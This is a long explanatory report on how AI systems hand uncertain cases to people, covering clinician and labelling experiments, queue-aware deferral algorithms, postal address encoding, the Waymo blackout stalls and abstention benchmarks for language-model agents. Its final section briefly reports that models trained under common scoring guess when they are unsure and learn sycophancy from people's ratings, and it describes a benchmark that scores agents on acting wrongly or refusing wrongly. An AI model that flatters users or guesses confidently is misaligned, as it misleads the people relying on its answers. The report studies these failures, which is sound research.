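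The sample of human decisions needn't cover every record. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with 50,000 images that had true labels but no human decisions, and 5,000 that had both. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a simulated person would err, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated person alone, and it handed over about half the images. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people often make similar mistakes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extend the method, and the second cites a 2025 paper on missing expert decisions.

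A firm should also check the combined system's errors for each group it affects. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests on tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. For the simulated person, the gap was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their separate confidence scores, the gap grew to 44.9 points.

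These calculations all assume that people will decide a handed-over case the same way they would without the system. Experiments have tested this assumption, though in fields other than logistics.

### Clinicians who learn that the model has abstained

For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine of 45 written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. For each case, the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

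Clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a score for every condition and 134 to see a version that replaced doubtful scores with the message "the model defers to you".

The researchers chose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold by comparing the predictions with the known diagnoses. They included a few correct ones because no real system would choose perfectly. The study measures how clinicians react to abstention, but can't show how well a working system would choose when to abstain. The results below cover only the decisions on those 28 predictions.

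| | No AI | Predictions shown, about 90% wrong | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. False negatives rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, so a firm that tracked only accuracy could conclude that abstention had mostly solved the problem.

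Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the difference from that baseline. This order doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, whose false negatives were practically the same.

The effect may depend on experience with decision-support tools. When the model abstained, false negatives rose by 13 percentage points over the baseline among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

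A missed delay costs the distributor $10,000. If its reviewers reacted as the clinicians did and missed 11 more of every 100 late containers, each late container handed over would cost an average of $1,100 more, which is more than twice the price of a review.

### A labelling aid that stays silent

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, studied a much simpler task. Online workers read phrases from shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated aid suggested the correct label for every clear phrase. On the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third group none. The analysis covers 108 people.

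| Aid's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Workers' accuracy on them | Rated competence (1 to 7) | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions reduced people's accuracy far more than correct ones raised it. If their accuracy changed in proportion to the share of correct suggestions, an aid would have to be right on about 79% of ambiguous phrases for showing its suggestions to be better than withholding them. That accuracy would be unusual for an aid on phrases it classifies as ambiguous.

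Many workers didn't notice the effect. Of the workers who got wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions hadn't influenced them, so a firm can't find out how much its system sways planners by asking them.

The competence ratings don't differ significantly between the groups, and Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining doesn't have to damage a system's credibility. This is weak evidence, because the workers rated an aid that was wrong on all ten ambiguous phrases as competent as one that was always right, so they apparently couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. A planner learns within weeks whether a ship was late, and may judge a system's abstentions more harshly or more kindly once the outcomes are known.

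### Is silence neutral?

The labelling study can't show whether a silent aid affects people's decisions compared with having no aid, because it had no unaided group. The wildlife study comes closer to showing this. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs each, all of which the model had handed over, and varied the message beside them. The two figures in the table are estimates derived from the published averages.

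| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had abstained made them more accurate in Bondi and colleagues' study. The researchers suspect that people looked harder because the message warned them the photograph was difficult, but the study didn't measure how long they took. The system would hand over only about 1% of all photographs, so a gain of 3.5 percentage points on those adds less than 0.04 points to overall accuracy.

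A message about abstention therefore helped in one experiment and increased missed treatments in another. One important difference is that the wildlife study asked a single question per photograph, while the clinicians saw scores for some conditions and an abstention message in place of others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as "nothing found". Another possible explanation is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily and crowded out the rest.

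Neither explanation fits the data completely. If clinicians had read the message as "nothing found", they should have treated less often overall, and unneeded treatments should have fallen along with needed ones. Unneeded treatments stayed at about the baseline rate (41% against 40%), but the intervals are very wide (19% to 68% for the 41%), so the study could have missed a moderate fall. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, which suggests that the message had some effect beyond a simple "no".

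The distributor still can't safely assume that planners will read a blank as the system giving no prediction. Suppose its screen has warnings for late arrival, customs hold and damage for each container. If the first two show scores and the damage warning is blank, a busy planner could easily assume the container is undamaged. No experiment described here tested such a screen, but the clinicians faced a similar layout.

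### What a handover message should say

In the wildlife study, people did better when they were told that the system had abstained than when they were given the case without comment. Two domain experts who took the same test also did better with the message, but Bondi and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with the task and people's expertise.

The evidence against showing the withheld prediction is stronger, since wrong predictions lowered accuracy in all three experiments. The wildlife study shows how predictions can do harm even when half of them are right. People followed the model more when they were unsure, and they tended to be unsure about the same photographs that the model got wrong. Seeing only the prediction, with no mention of abstention, lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on those photographs and raised it by 5.1 on the ones the model got right. A system that abstains on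 its least reliable cases shouldn't show its best guess next to the decision button.

Telling people once that abstention isn't a negative finding doesn't seem to be enough. Clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm before continuing that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", and they still missed more treatments. Repeating the point on each case might work better, as might the additional training that Jabbour and colleagues propose, but these experiments included neither.

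A message could also give the reason for abstaining, an option Papenmeier and colleagues leave to future work. For the container, it might read, "The system has made no prediction about late arrival. The carrier reports the 14th, but the port queue suggests the 18th. A delay has not been ruled out. If nobody decides by noon on Wednesday, no flight will be booked." This gives the reviewer the conflicting evidence and the fallback without the model's guess. The wording is a proposal based on the experiments, and the distributor should test it on past containers with known arrival dates before relying on it.

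### Who should decide how much stock to order?

The best evidence from logistics on this question is indirect, because none of the systems tested abstained and a person got advice on every decision. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined people, language models and a standard operations-research algorithm that calculates orders from past demand, expected delivery time and the costs of holding too much or too little stock.

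The first experiment compared automated methods on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of which used real sales from the fashion retailer H&M. The score is profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over. The algorithm alone scored 0.445, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. The model scored 0.538 when it saw the algorithm's recommendation and could override it.

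No single method was best everywhere. When demand was stable and deliveries were predictable, the algorithm scored 0.802 and the language model 0.653, partly because the model treated random variation as trends. When delivery times varied and a quarter of orders never arrived, the algorithm, which kept counting lost orders as stock in transit, fell to 0.154, while the model with the algorithm's advice scored 0.385. Across all the tests with predictable deliveries, the best results came when the model forecast demand and the algorithm calculated the order.

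Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom game with 69 participants and three products. Each participant played under as many as three arrangements, one per product, in random order.

| Who placed the orders | Advice available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | none | 0.376 |
| Language model | algorithm | 0.482 |
| Language model | algorithm, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
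| Person | algorithm | 0.466 |
| Person | algorithm and language model, with the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People did best when they made the final decision with both kinds of advice. They did better this way than in any other arrangement involving people, and better than the unaided language model, and each difference was statistically significant. Results were worse when people gave only occasional guidance than when they controlled the order. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way to give guidance could narrow or reverse that gap.

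An average gain like this could arise without real teamwork, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues rule this out as the whole explanation by comparing two distributions: people's scores with the model's advice, and the better of the model's score and the person's score without advice. If, for example, 70% of the second distribution fell below some score but only 10% of the first did, at least 60% of people must have done better with the advice than they or the model would have done separately. The actual lower bounds on this share for the three products were 60%, 30% and 36%. The average gain per person by this measure was clearly above zero for only one product, so some people with the advice must have scored below the better of the two separate scores.

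This result is better than usual. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that teams of people and AI often fail to beat the better of the two working alone. They also cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies, where planners' small changes to computer forecasts tended to reduce accuracy and large changes tended to improve it. This may mean that planners should change a forecast only when they have a substantial reason.

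Advice improved people's decisions in the game, but predictions made them worse in the wildlife study. The wildlife model had already set aside its easy cases, and its predictions on the rest were right half the time. The game's players saw advice on every order, including many where the advice was good, and could read the reasons behind it. The two results are compatible, but a rule about advice drawn from one arrangement may not hold in the other.

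The game also shows a limit of handing over only doubtful cases. Participants added value when they noticed surges in demand, seasonal changes and lost orders that the language model had missed. For the product with lost deliveries, the model sometimes followed the algorithm's low recommendation, and participants ordered more. A system that handed over only low-confidence cases might never have handed over these orders, because missing a lost delivery need not lower the model's confidence. Having a person check every order would catch more of them, but the game's scores don't account for the participants' time, and a firm with thousands of products has a limited number of reviewers.

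## What happens when many cases are handed over at once?

A firm with few reviewers can't treat the burden of a handover as fixed. Each review takes time that the reviewer could have spent on another case, so handing over the same container is a greater burden on a busy morning than on a quiet one.

### How one handover delays the rest

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, give a formula for the expected cost of clearing a queue. Time passes in rounds. If $b$ cases are waiting, each costs $c$ per round to keep waiting, and the reviewer finishes a case in any round with probability $\mu$, the cost is

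$$D(b) = \frac{c\,b(b+1)}{2\mu}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, a review takes two rounds on average. In a queue of four cases, all four wait during the first review, three during the second, two during the third, and one during the last, so the expected total is $2 \times (4+3+2+1) = 20$. For a queue of five, the total is 30.

The fifth case therefore adds 10 rounds to the total waiting time, although its own review takes only two. If it joins the back of the queue, it waits all 10 rounds itself. If the reviewer takes it first, it still adds 10, because it waits two rounds and each of the other four cases waits two rounds longer.

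The formula leaves out cases that arrive later, which also wait longer. Suppose a review takes half an hour, four containers are waiting, and new ones arrive at random at 80% of the reviewer's capacity. On average, another 16 containers will arrive before the queue is empty. If the system hands over one more container now, all 16 will wait an extra half-hour. If new containers arrive at 50% of capacity, only four will wait longer.

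For the parts distributor, a longer wait makes a review more expensive, partly because the last flight may leave before anyone has decided about a container at the back of the queue. Suppose a review costs $500 plus $175 for each container already waiting. The limits of the review band come from the same formulas as before, with a needless flight costing $2,000 and a missed delay costing $10,000.

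| Containers waiting | Cost of a review | Review pays between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 5% and 75% |
| 2 | $850 | 8.5% and 57.5% |
| 4 | $1,200 | 12% and 40% |
| 6 | $1,550 | 15.5% and 22.5% |
| 7 | $1,725 | nowhere |

With four containers waiting, the planner should book a flight for a container with a 50% chance of delay, because booking has an expected cost of $1,000 and a review would cost $1,200. A container with a 10% chance of delay should get neither a flight nor a review. As the queue grows, the band of probabilities that justify a review narrows toward one in six, where a review saves the most.

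A required coverage of 80% keeps handovers at an average of 20 in every 100 cases, but all 20 may come on the same morning.

### Posts waiting for a moderator

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, were among the first to include the queue of cases awaiting human review in the theory of handover. They model a social platform that must decide which posts to remove. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023: about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

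Platforms typically estimate how harmful a post is, then remove it if the estimate is above one fixed threshold, keep it if the estimate is below a lower one, and send it to a person if it falls in between. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are. In a surge, too many posts fall between the thresholds and reviews come late. When few posts arrive, the platform still misjudges posts just outside the thresholds, even though reviewers have time to spare.

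They also object to using the average harm of a kind of post to decide what to review. Suppose every type A post does slight harm, 0.1 units a day. Among type B posts, 80% are benign and 20% are harmful. Removing a benign one loses 1 unit of value a day, and keeping a harmful one does 2 units of damage a day. Type A is closer to the borderline between keeping and removing, since its average harm is 0.1 and type B's is −0.4. But reviewing a type A post is useless, because the platform already knows it should remove all of them. For type B, the better automatic decision is to keep the post, which loses an average of $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ units a day, and a review could avoid this loss.

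Their algorithm, BACID, multiplies this avoidable loss by the number of periods the post will stay in circulation, so a type B post that lasts ten days has a total avoidable loss of 4. BACID sends a post to a reviewer only if this total, multiplied by a weight, is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1, the type B post would go to review if three others were waiting but not if four were. The reviewer then takes a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

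Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, the extra loss compared with a benchmark that has the same limited review capacity. If a platform uses only AI or sends everything to people, average regret can grow in proportion to the maximum lifetime of a post. They prove that BACID's average regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so the bound doubles when the maximum lifetime quadruples. No deterministic policy can improve on this rate in general. The result holds even if arrivals and the number of reviewers change over time.

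The model assumes that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm. It also assumes that the platform can quickly decide any post automatically, an option a firm may lack if nobody will let the system act without approval.

### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

Saketos and colleagues study a language model that answers questions, with a human expert as backup. The system receives only a confidence level for each answer. In the experiments, the model answers every question 20 times, and the confidence level is the share of those answers that match the most common one.

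Let $h_j$ be the share of answers at confidence level $j$ that are right, and $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer. Let $M_t(b)$ be the full cost of handing over a question in round $t$ when $b$ others are waiting. It includes the expert's fee and the expected increase in all future costs from a longer queue. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy is to hand over the question when

$$h_j < 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

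This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty that depends on the backlog. In most of the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the expert finishes a question in 35% of rounds. With these values, the threshold for the last question of a run is 69% when the queue is empty, 52% with two questions waiting, 35% with four and 18% with six. Thresholds are lower earlier in the run because a handover also delays questions that have not yet arrived.

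The system would therefore send an answer with a 40% chance of being right to the expert if the queue held two questions, but give it to the user if the queue held four. With four questions, this is the better choice because the expert's time would prevent more errors on the others, though it looks careless to anyone who sees only that one question.

### Only handed-over cases get checked

The rule requires $h_j$, which is unknown at the start. The system can learn it only from the questions it hands over, since nobody checks the answers it gives directly. Researchers call this selective feedback. The feedback is also delayed by the time each question waits in the queue.

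When a system gets feedback only on the answers it hands over, some mistakes become permanent. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right half the time and the threshold is 70%, so the system should hand them over. There is a one in eight chance that the first three answers the expert checks are all correct, in which case a system that uses the observed average will estimate an accuracy of 100%. It then stops handing over these answers and gets no more checks, so the error is never corrected. If the first three answers are all wrong, the system estimates an accuracy of 0%, but it keeps handing over answers and the further checks soon improve the estimate.

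The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, is pessimistic on purpose. In place of the observed average $\hat h$, it uses the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the checks so far. After $N$ checks, in a run of $T$ rounds, this is the smallest $q$ for which

$$N \cdot \mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \log T + \log\log T$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how surprising an observed share of $\hat h$ would be if the true accuracy were $q$. In a run of 100,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three give a lower bound of about 1%, so the system keeps asking. With a threshold of 70%, it would start to trust the level after 40 correct answers in a row, or after about 120 checks of which 90% were correct.

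This caution causes some unnecessary reviews early on, which also lengthen the queue. KL-PBD limits them by applying the backlog-dependent threshold to its pessimistic estimates, so it explores less when the expert is busy. Saketos and colleagues prove that its regret, measured here against a policy that knows every $h_j$ from the start, grows at most roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would raise the bound about tenfold.

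Lykouris and Weng deal with the same problem differently. Their learning version of BACID uses the highest plausible estimate of a review's benefit, which encourages reviews of unfamiliar types of post. They show that this isn't enough, because the estimate counts only the benefit to the post under review and ignores how the label would improve decisions about later posts. They therefore add a separate priority queue for posts whose labels would be most informative, and limit it to one post at a time so that learning can't occupy all the reviewers. Setting aside a fixed part of the staff for labelling would be simpler, but they would keep labelling even when the main queue was overflowing.

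The distributor has an advantage over both systems because it learns when every ship docks, whether or not anyone reviewed the container. It can therefore check its decisions about lateness without extra review. Selective feedback would matter for judgements it can't check this way, such as whether a carrier's email announces a delay.

### What the queue-aware rule gains

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on questions from medical entrance examinations, answered by a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since even when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. The table gives the regret over 50,000 questions, in units of one wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version of the algorithm, and the last column shows KL-PBD+ when it ignores the queue unless the queue is full.

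| Chance per round that the expert finishes a question | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | KL-PBD+ without queue awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 84 | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 70 | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 81 | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 113 | 42 | 42 |

When the expert finishes every question immediately, no queue forms and the last two columns are identical. With the slowest expert, ignoring the queue does as much harm as about one extra wrong answer for every six questions. At that speed, the two algorithms in the study that ignore the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds.

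A simulation with artificial data shows how much a fast reviewer helps. The penalty is 2 for each wrong answer and 0.10 per round for each waiting question. Without help, the model would be right 67.8% of the time.

| Chance per round that the expert finishes a question | Average threshold | Average queue | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 0.74 | 77.1% |
| 40% | 51% | 0.70 | 84.5% |
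| 60% | 66% | 0.55 | 90.7% |
| 80% | 76% | 0.37 | 96.0% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 0 | 99.4% |

The average queue is short at every speed because the system hands over fewer cases when the expert is slow. A manager who watched only the queue would miss the rise in the share of wrong answers, from under 1% to 23%, as the expert gets slower. Raising the assumed penalty for waiting has a similar effect. In another simulation with the expert at 50%, raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 per round cut the share of cases handed over from 50% to 23%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 81%.

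Pessimism helped greatly when the confidence scores were misleading. Across 100,000 medical questions, the version that used observed averages had a regret of 2,237, compared with 100 for KL-PBD. The averages version also depended heavily on luck. On competition mathematics with a weaker language model, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and the runs with fewer handovers generally did worse.

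Learning isn't always necessary, though. In the same mathematics test, the model's confidence was nearly calibrated, and a policy that used it directly had a regret of 102. KL-PBD had a regret of 299 because it used reviews to learn what the confidence scores already showed. A firm with calibrated scores and a stable task could use the queue-aware threshold without the learning.

All these results assume that the expert is always right. The 99.4% in the table counts every handed-over question as correct, and the experiments on real questions used recorded answers in place of people. The clinicians and photograph labellers in earlier experiments were far from perfect. If an expert is wrong in 10% of cases, each handover adds an expected 0.1 errors, which lowers the threshold for the last question by ten points, from 69% to 59% when the queue is empty. Expert errors could do more harm to learning,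 because if an expert tends to approve the model's wrong answers, the algorithm will learn to treat those answers as reliable and stop handing them over.

KL-PBD also assumes that the questions are independent, so it allows for a run of hard questions by chance but not for a single event that makes hundreds of answers doubtful in the same hour.

### Addresses that a machine can't read

The US Postal Service hands over unreadable addresses to people on a large scale, and for most of the year it is fair to assume that these handovers are independent of one another. A sorting machine photographs each envelope and tries to read the address. If it fails, it sends the image to a remote encoding centre, where a clerk types enough of the address for the machine to sort the letter. The Postal Service had 55 of these centres in the 1990s and now has one, in Salt Lake City. As the machines got better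 at reading addresses, far fewer images needed a clerk.

One person's bad handwriting doesn't affect the next person's. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 letters an hour, and each has an independent 2% chance of being unreadable. Clerks will get images of 20 unreadable letters an hour on average, and a team that can handle 30 will be overloaded in only a little over 1% of hours. The excess in those hours is a few images, which the team can clear in the next hour.

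Pooling makes the work steadier still. In an invented example, 55 centres that each receive an average of 20 images an hour need capacity for 30 apiece, or 1,650 in all. A single centre receiving all 1,100 could offer the same protection with capacity for about 1,175, because a busy hour for one machine usually coincides with a quiet hour for another. This reduction of almost 30% in capacity comes only from the machines' busy hours being independent, without any improvement in the machines. Some surges do have a common cause, such as handwritten Christmas cards, but managers can hire extra staff for Christmas in advance.

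A delayed image also does little harm to other mail, because the machine can set the letter aside and keep sorting while the clerk works on the address.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Fortune, 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. Many traffic signals went dark, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on.

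Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

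Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The company noticed dark signals as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

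Meanwhile, the mayor was asking Waymo for help. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces his 5:46 p.m. text to Waymo's chief executive, which said that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He sent five messages in three hours, and at 8:24 p.m. she replied that all the locations he had listed were clear.

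A backlog like this can build up within minutes. For example, if remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 come in, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait five minutes. Even if requests then fall to 30 a minute, the queue will take another 20 minutes to clear. Waymo hasn't published the actual rates for that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One worker for every 43 cars is ample if cars rarely need help and rarely need it at the same time.

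### How many cars stopped?

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled. Its representative called the figure a trade secret at a hearing in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed in the filing that its cars had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more and, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help.

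The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later described the same events as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. If only 829 were in the area, that figure must count stops, including repeat stops by the same car. Waymo adds that some of the stops were not at dark signals and were caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest is consistent with the Authority's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which is just under 4% of the 1,593 stops.

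The two accounts differ more on the harm to emergency services. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move and declines to speculate about anything else. According to the Authority's summary of a hearing before the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

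Waymo apologised at the hearing and confirmed that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to report problems such as a blocked fire engine. City officials reported that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. Its representatives would not tell the supervisors how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

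### What the critics blamed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to be at fault. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and argued that it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo's timeline partly supports this, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and every car still carrying passengers during that time could send more requests.

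Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the queue itself may have been badly managed. He has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which he warns can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so the order of replies mattered. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first achieves nothing. Smith labels this speculation and wrote most of it before Waymo gave its explanation. Neither the filing nor the hearing summary shows whether the order of replies made things worse.

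The outage may also have affected the connection between cars and remote workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Still, any system whose fallback depends on reaching a person faces this risk, because the same failure can create the need for help and cut off contact with the people who provide it.

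Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and Koopman has called for proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Extra remote staff would help only if they gave good advice. Senator Markey's office investigated seven robotaxi operators in 2026 and reports that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous instructions from remote workers, but that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

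### What changed afterwards

Waymo's filing describes two changes the company has already made. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals surge, so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, a Waymo director said that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance about dark signals at all (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the supervisors that it had set up a form of triage for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training.

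The regional marker is better than a lower confidence threshold. A question-answering system with a long queue can accept more wrong answers because each does little harm, but a car that enters a junction on weaker evidence might hit someone. The marker adds the missing information that the signal is dark because of a power cut and will stay dark, so many of the inputs should no longer be ambiguous. The evidence that the marker works comes from Waymo, and a real test would need another large outage or a realistic exercise.

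California Department of Motor Vehicles rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 require driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) adds that cars must clear an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. The rules followed several incidents, including the blackout, but a 2024 state law had already ordered the department to write a procedure for citing driverless cars.

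A newer law, Senate Bill 1246, allows penalties when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fines can reach $10,000, and from 2028 companies must also provide stronger operator support, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). As introduced, the bill included a limit on how many cars one remote operator could monitor, CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported. Such a limit would help with ordinary workloads, but in a blackout, the number of cars that need help in the same few minutes matters more than how many each operator normally monitors.

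### One cause, many ambiguous cases

The postal clerks and Waymo's remote workers both answer short questions about inputs that a machine can't resolve. Their jobs differ mainly in how the questions arrive, and an average workload figure can completely hide that difference.

The sorting machine in the earlier example hands over an average of 20 unreadable letters an hour to a team that can handle 30. Suppose that in one hour out of 100, a shared fault such as a smeared camera lens makes half the letters unreadable, and that the average in the other 99 hours is about 15. The long-run average is still 20, but the bad hour brings 500 images, almost 17 hours of work for the team. Pooling several machines doesn't help if they all have the same fault, and hiring enough clerks for the worst hour would leave nearly all of them idle the rest of the time.

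A firm can at least detect a shared cause early. If cases were independent, the hourly count would rarely differ from its average of 20 by more than ten, so a count of 40 is a reason to look for a shared cause before the queue gets long. Waymo's new alert works on this principle. The firm can then slow the flow of new cases, as Koopman wanted Waymo to do, or look for one piece of information that settles many cases together.

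For the distributor, a shared cause might be a strike that leaves 40 containers at the same port with uncertain arrival dates. A system that treats them as separate cases will order 40 reviews at $500 each, or $20,000 in total, and the last container may still be waiting for review when its flight leaves. If the system groups them by port, one reviewer can call the terminal, ask which berths are working, and apply the answer to all 40. That call needs more care than an ordinary review because a wrong answer could lead to up to 40 wrong commitments.

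## Do language models hold back when a request or the evidence is ambiguous?

The distributor could hand much of a planner's work to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Developers call such a model an agent when it can also use other software, for example to look up stock or book a flight. An agent can abstain by asking the customer for a missing date or passing the case to a planner. But unless a designer gives it a selection rule, whether it abstains depends on its training and instructions.

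### Why a model guesses

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this scoring rewards guessing. Because abstentions and errors score the same, the threshold for answering under Chow's rule falls to zero.

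Training a model to be helpful adds to the problem. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. Models therefore learn to go along with the user, a habit known as sycophancy, according to research reviewed in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026). A manager who gives contradictory instructions may get a plan when an objection would have been more useful.

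Much of the early research on abstention tested models on question answering. AbstentionBench (2025) contains about 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios. According to the summary in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem. The worst a model can do on such a test is give a wrong answer, whereas an agent can take an action that an apology won't undo, such as cancelling a reservation.

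### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. Each pair has two versions of the same task. In one, the agent has everything it needs and should do the task. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the data or the available tools gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. About half the pairs call for an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest call for a report.

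For the action tasks, a program checks whether the agent made the change, and the language model GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final reply was a refusal or a question. The agent passes the "should abstain" version only if it changed nothing and its reply was one of these. For reports, GPT-5.4's verdict is enough.

The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts fails every "should abstain" task, and one that always refuses fails every "should act" task, so both score zero. A simple average over all the tasks would give both 50%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $q$ gets both versions right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

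The table gives the results for all 17 models.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
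| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
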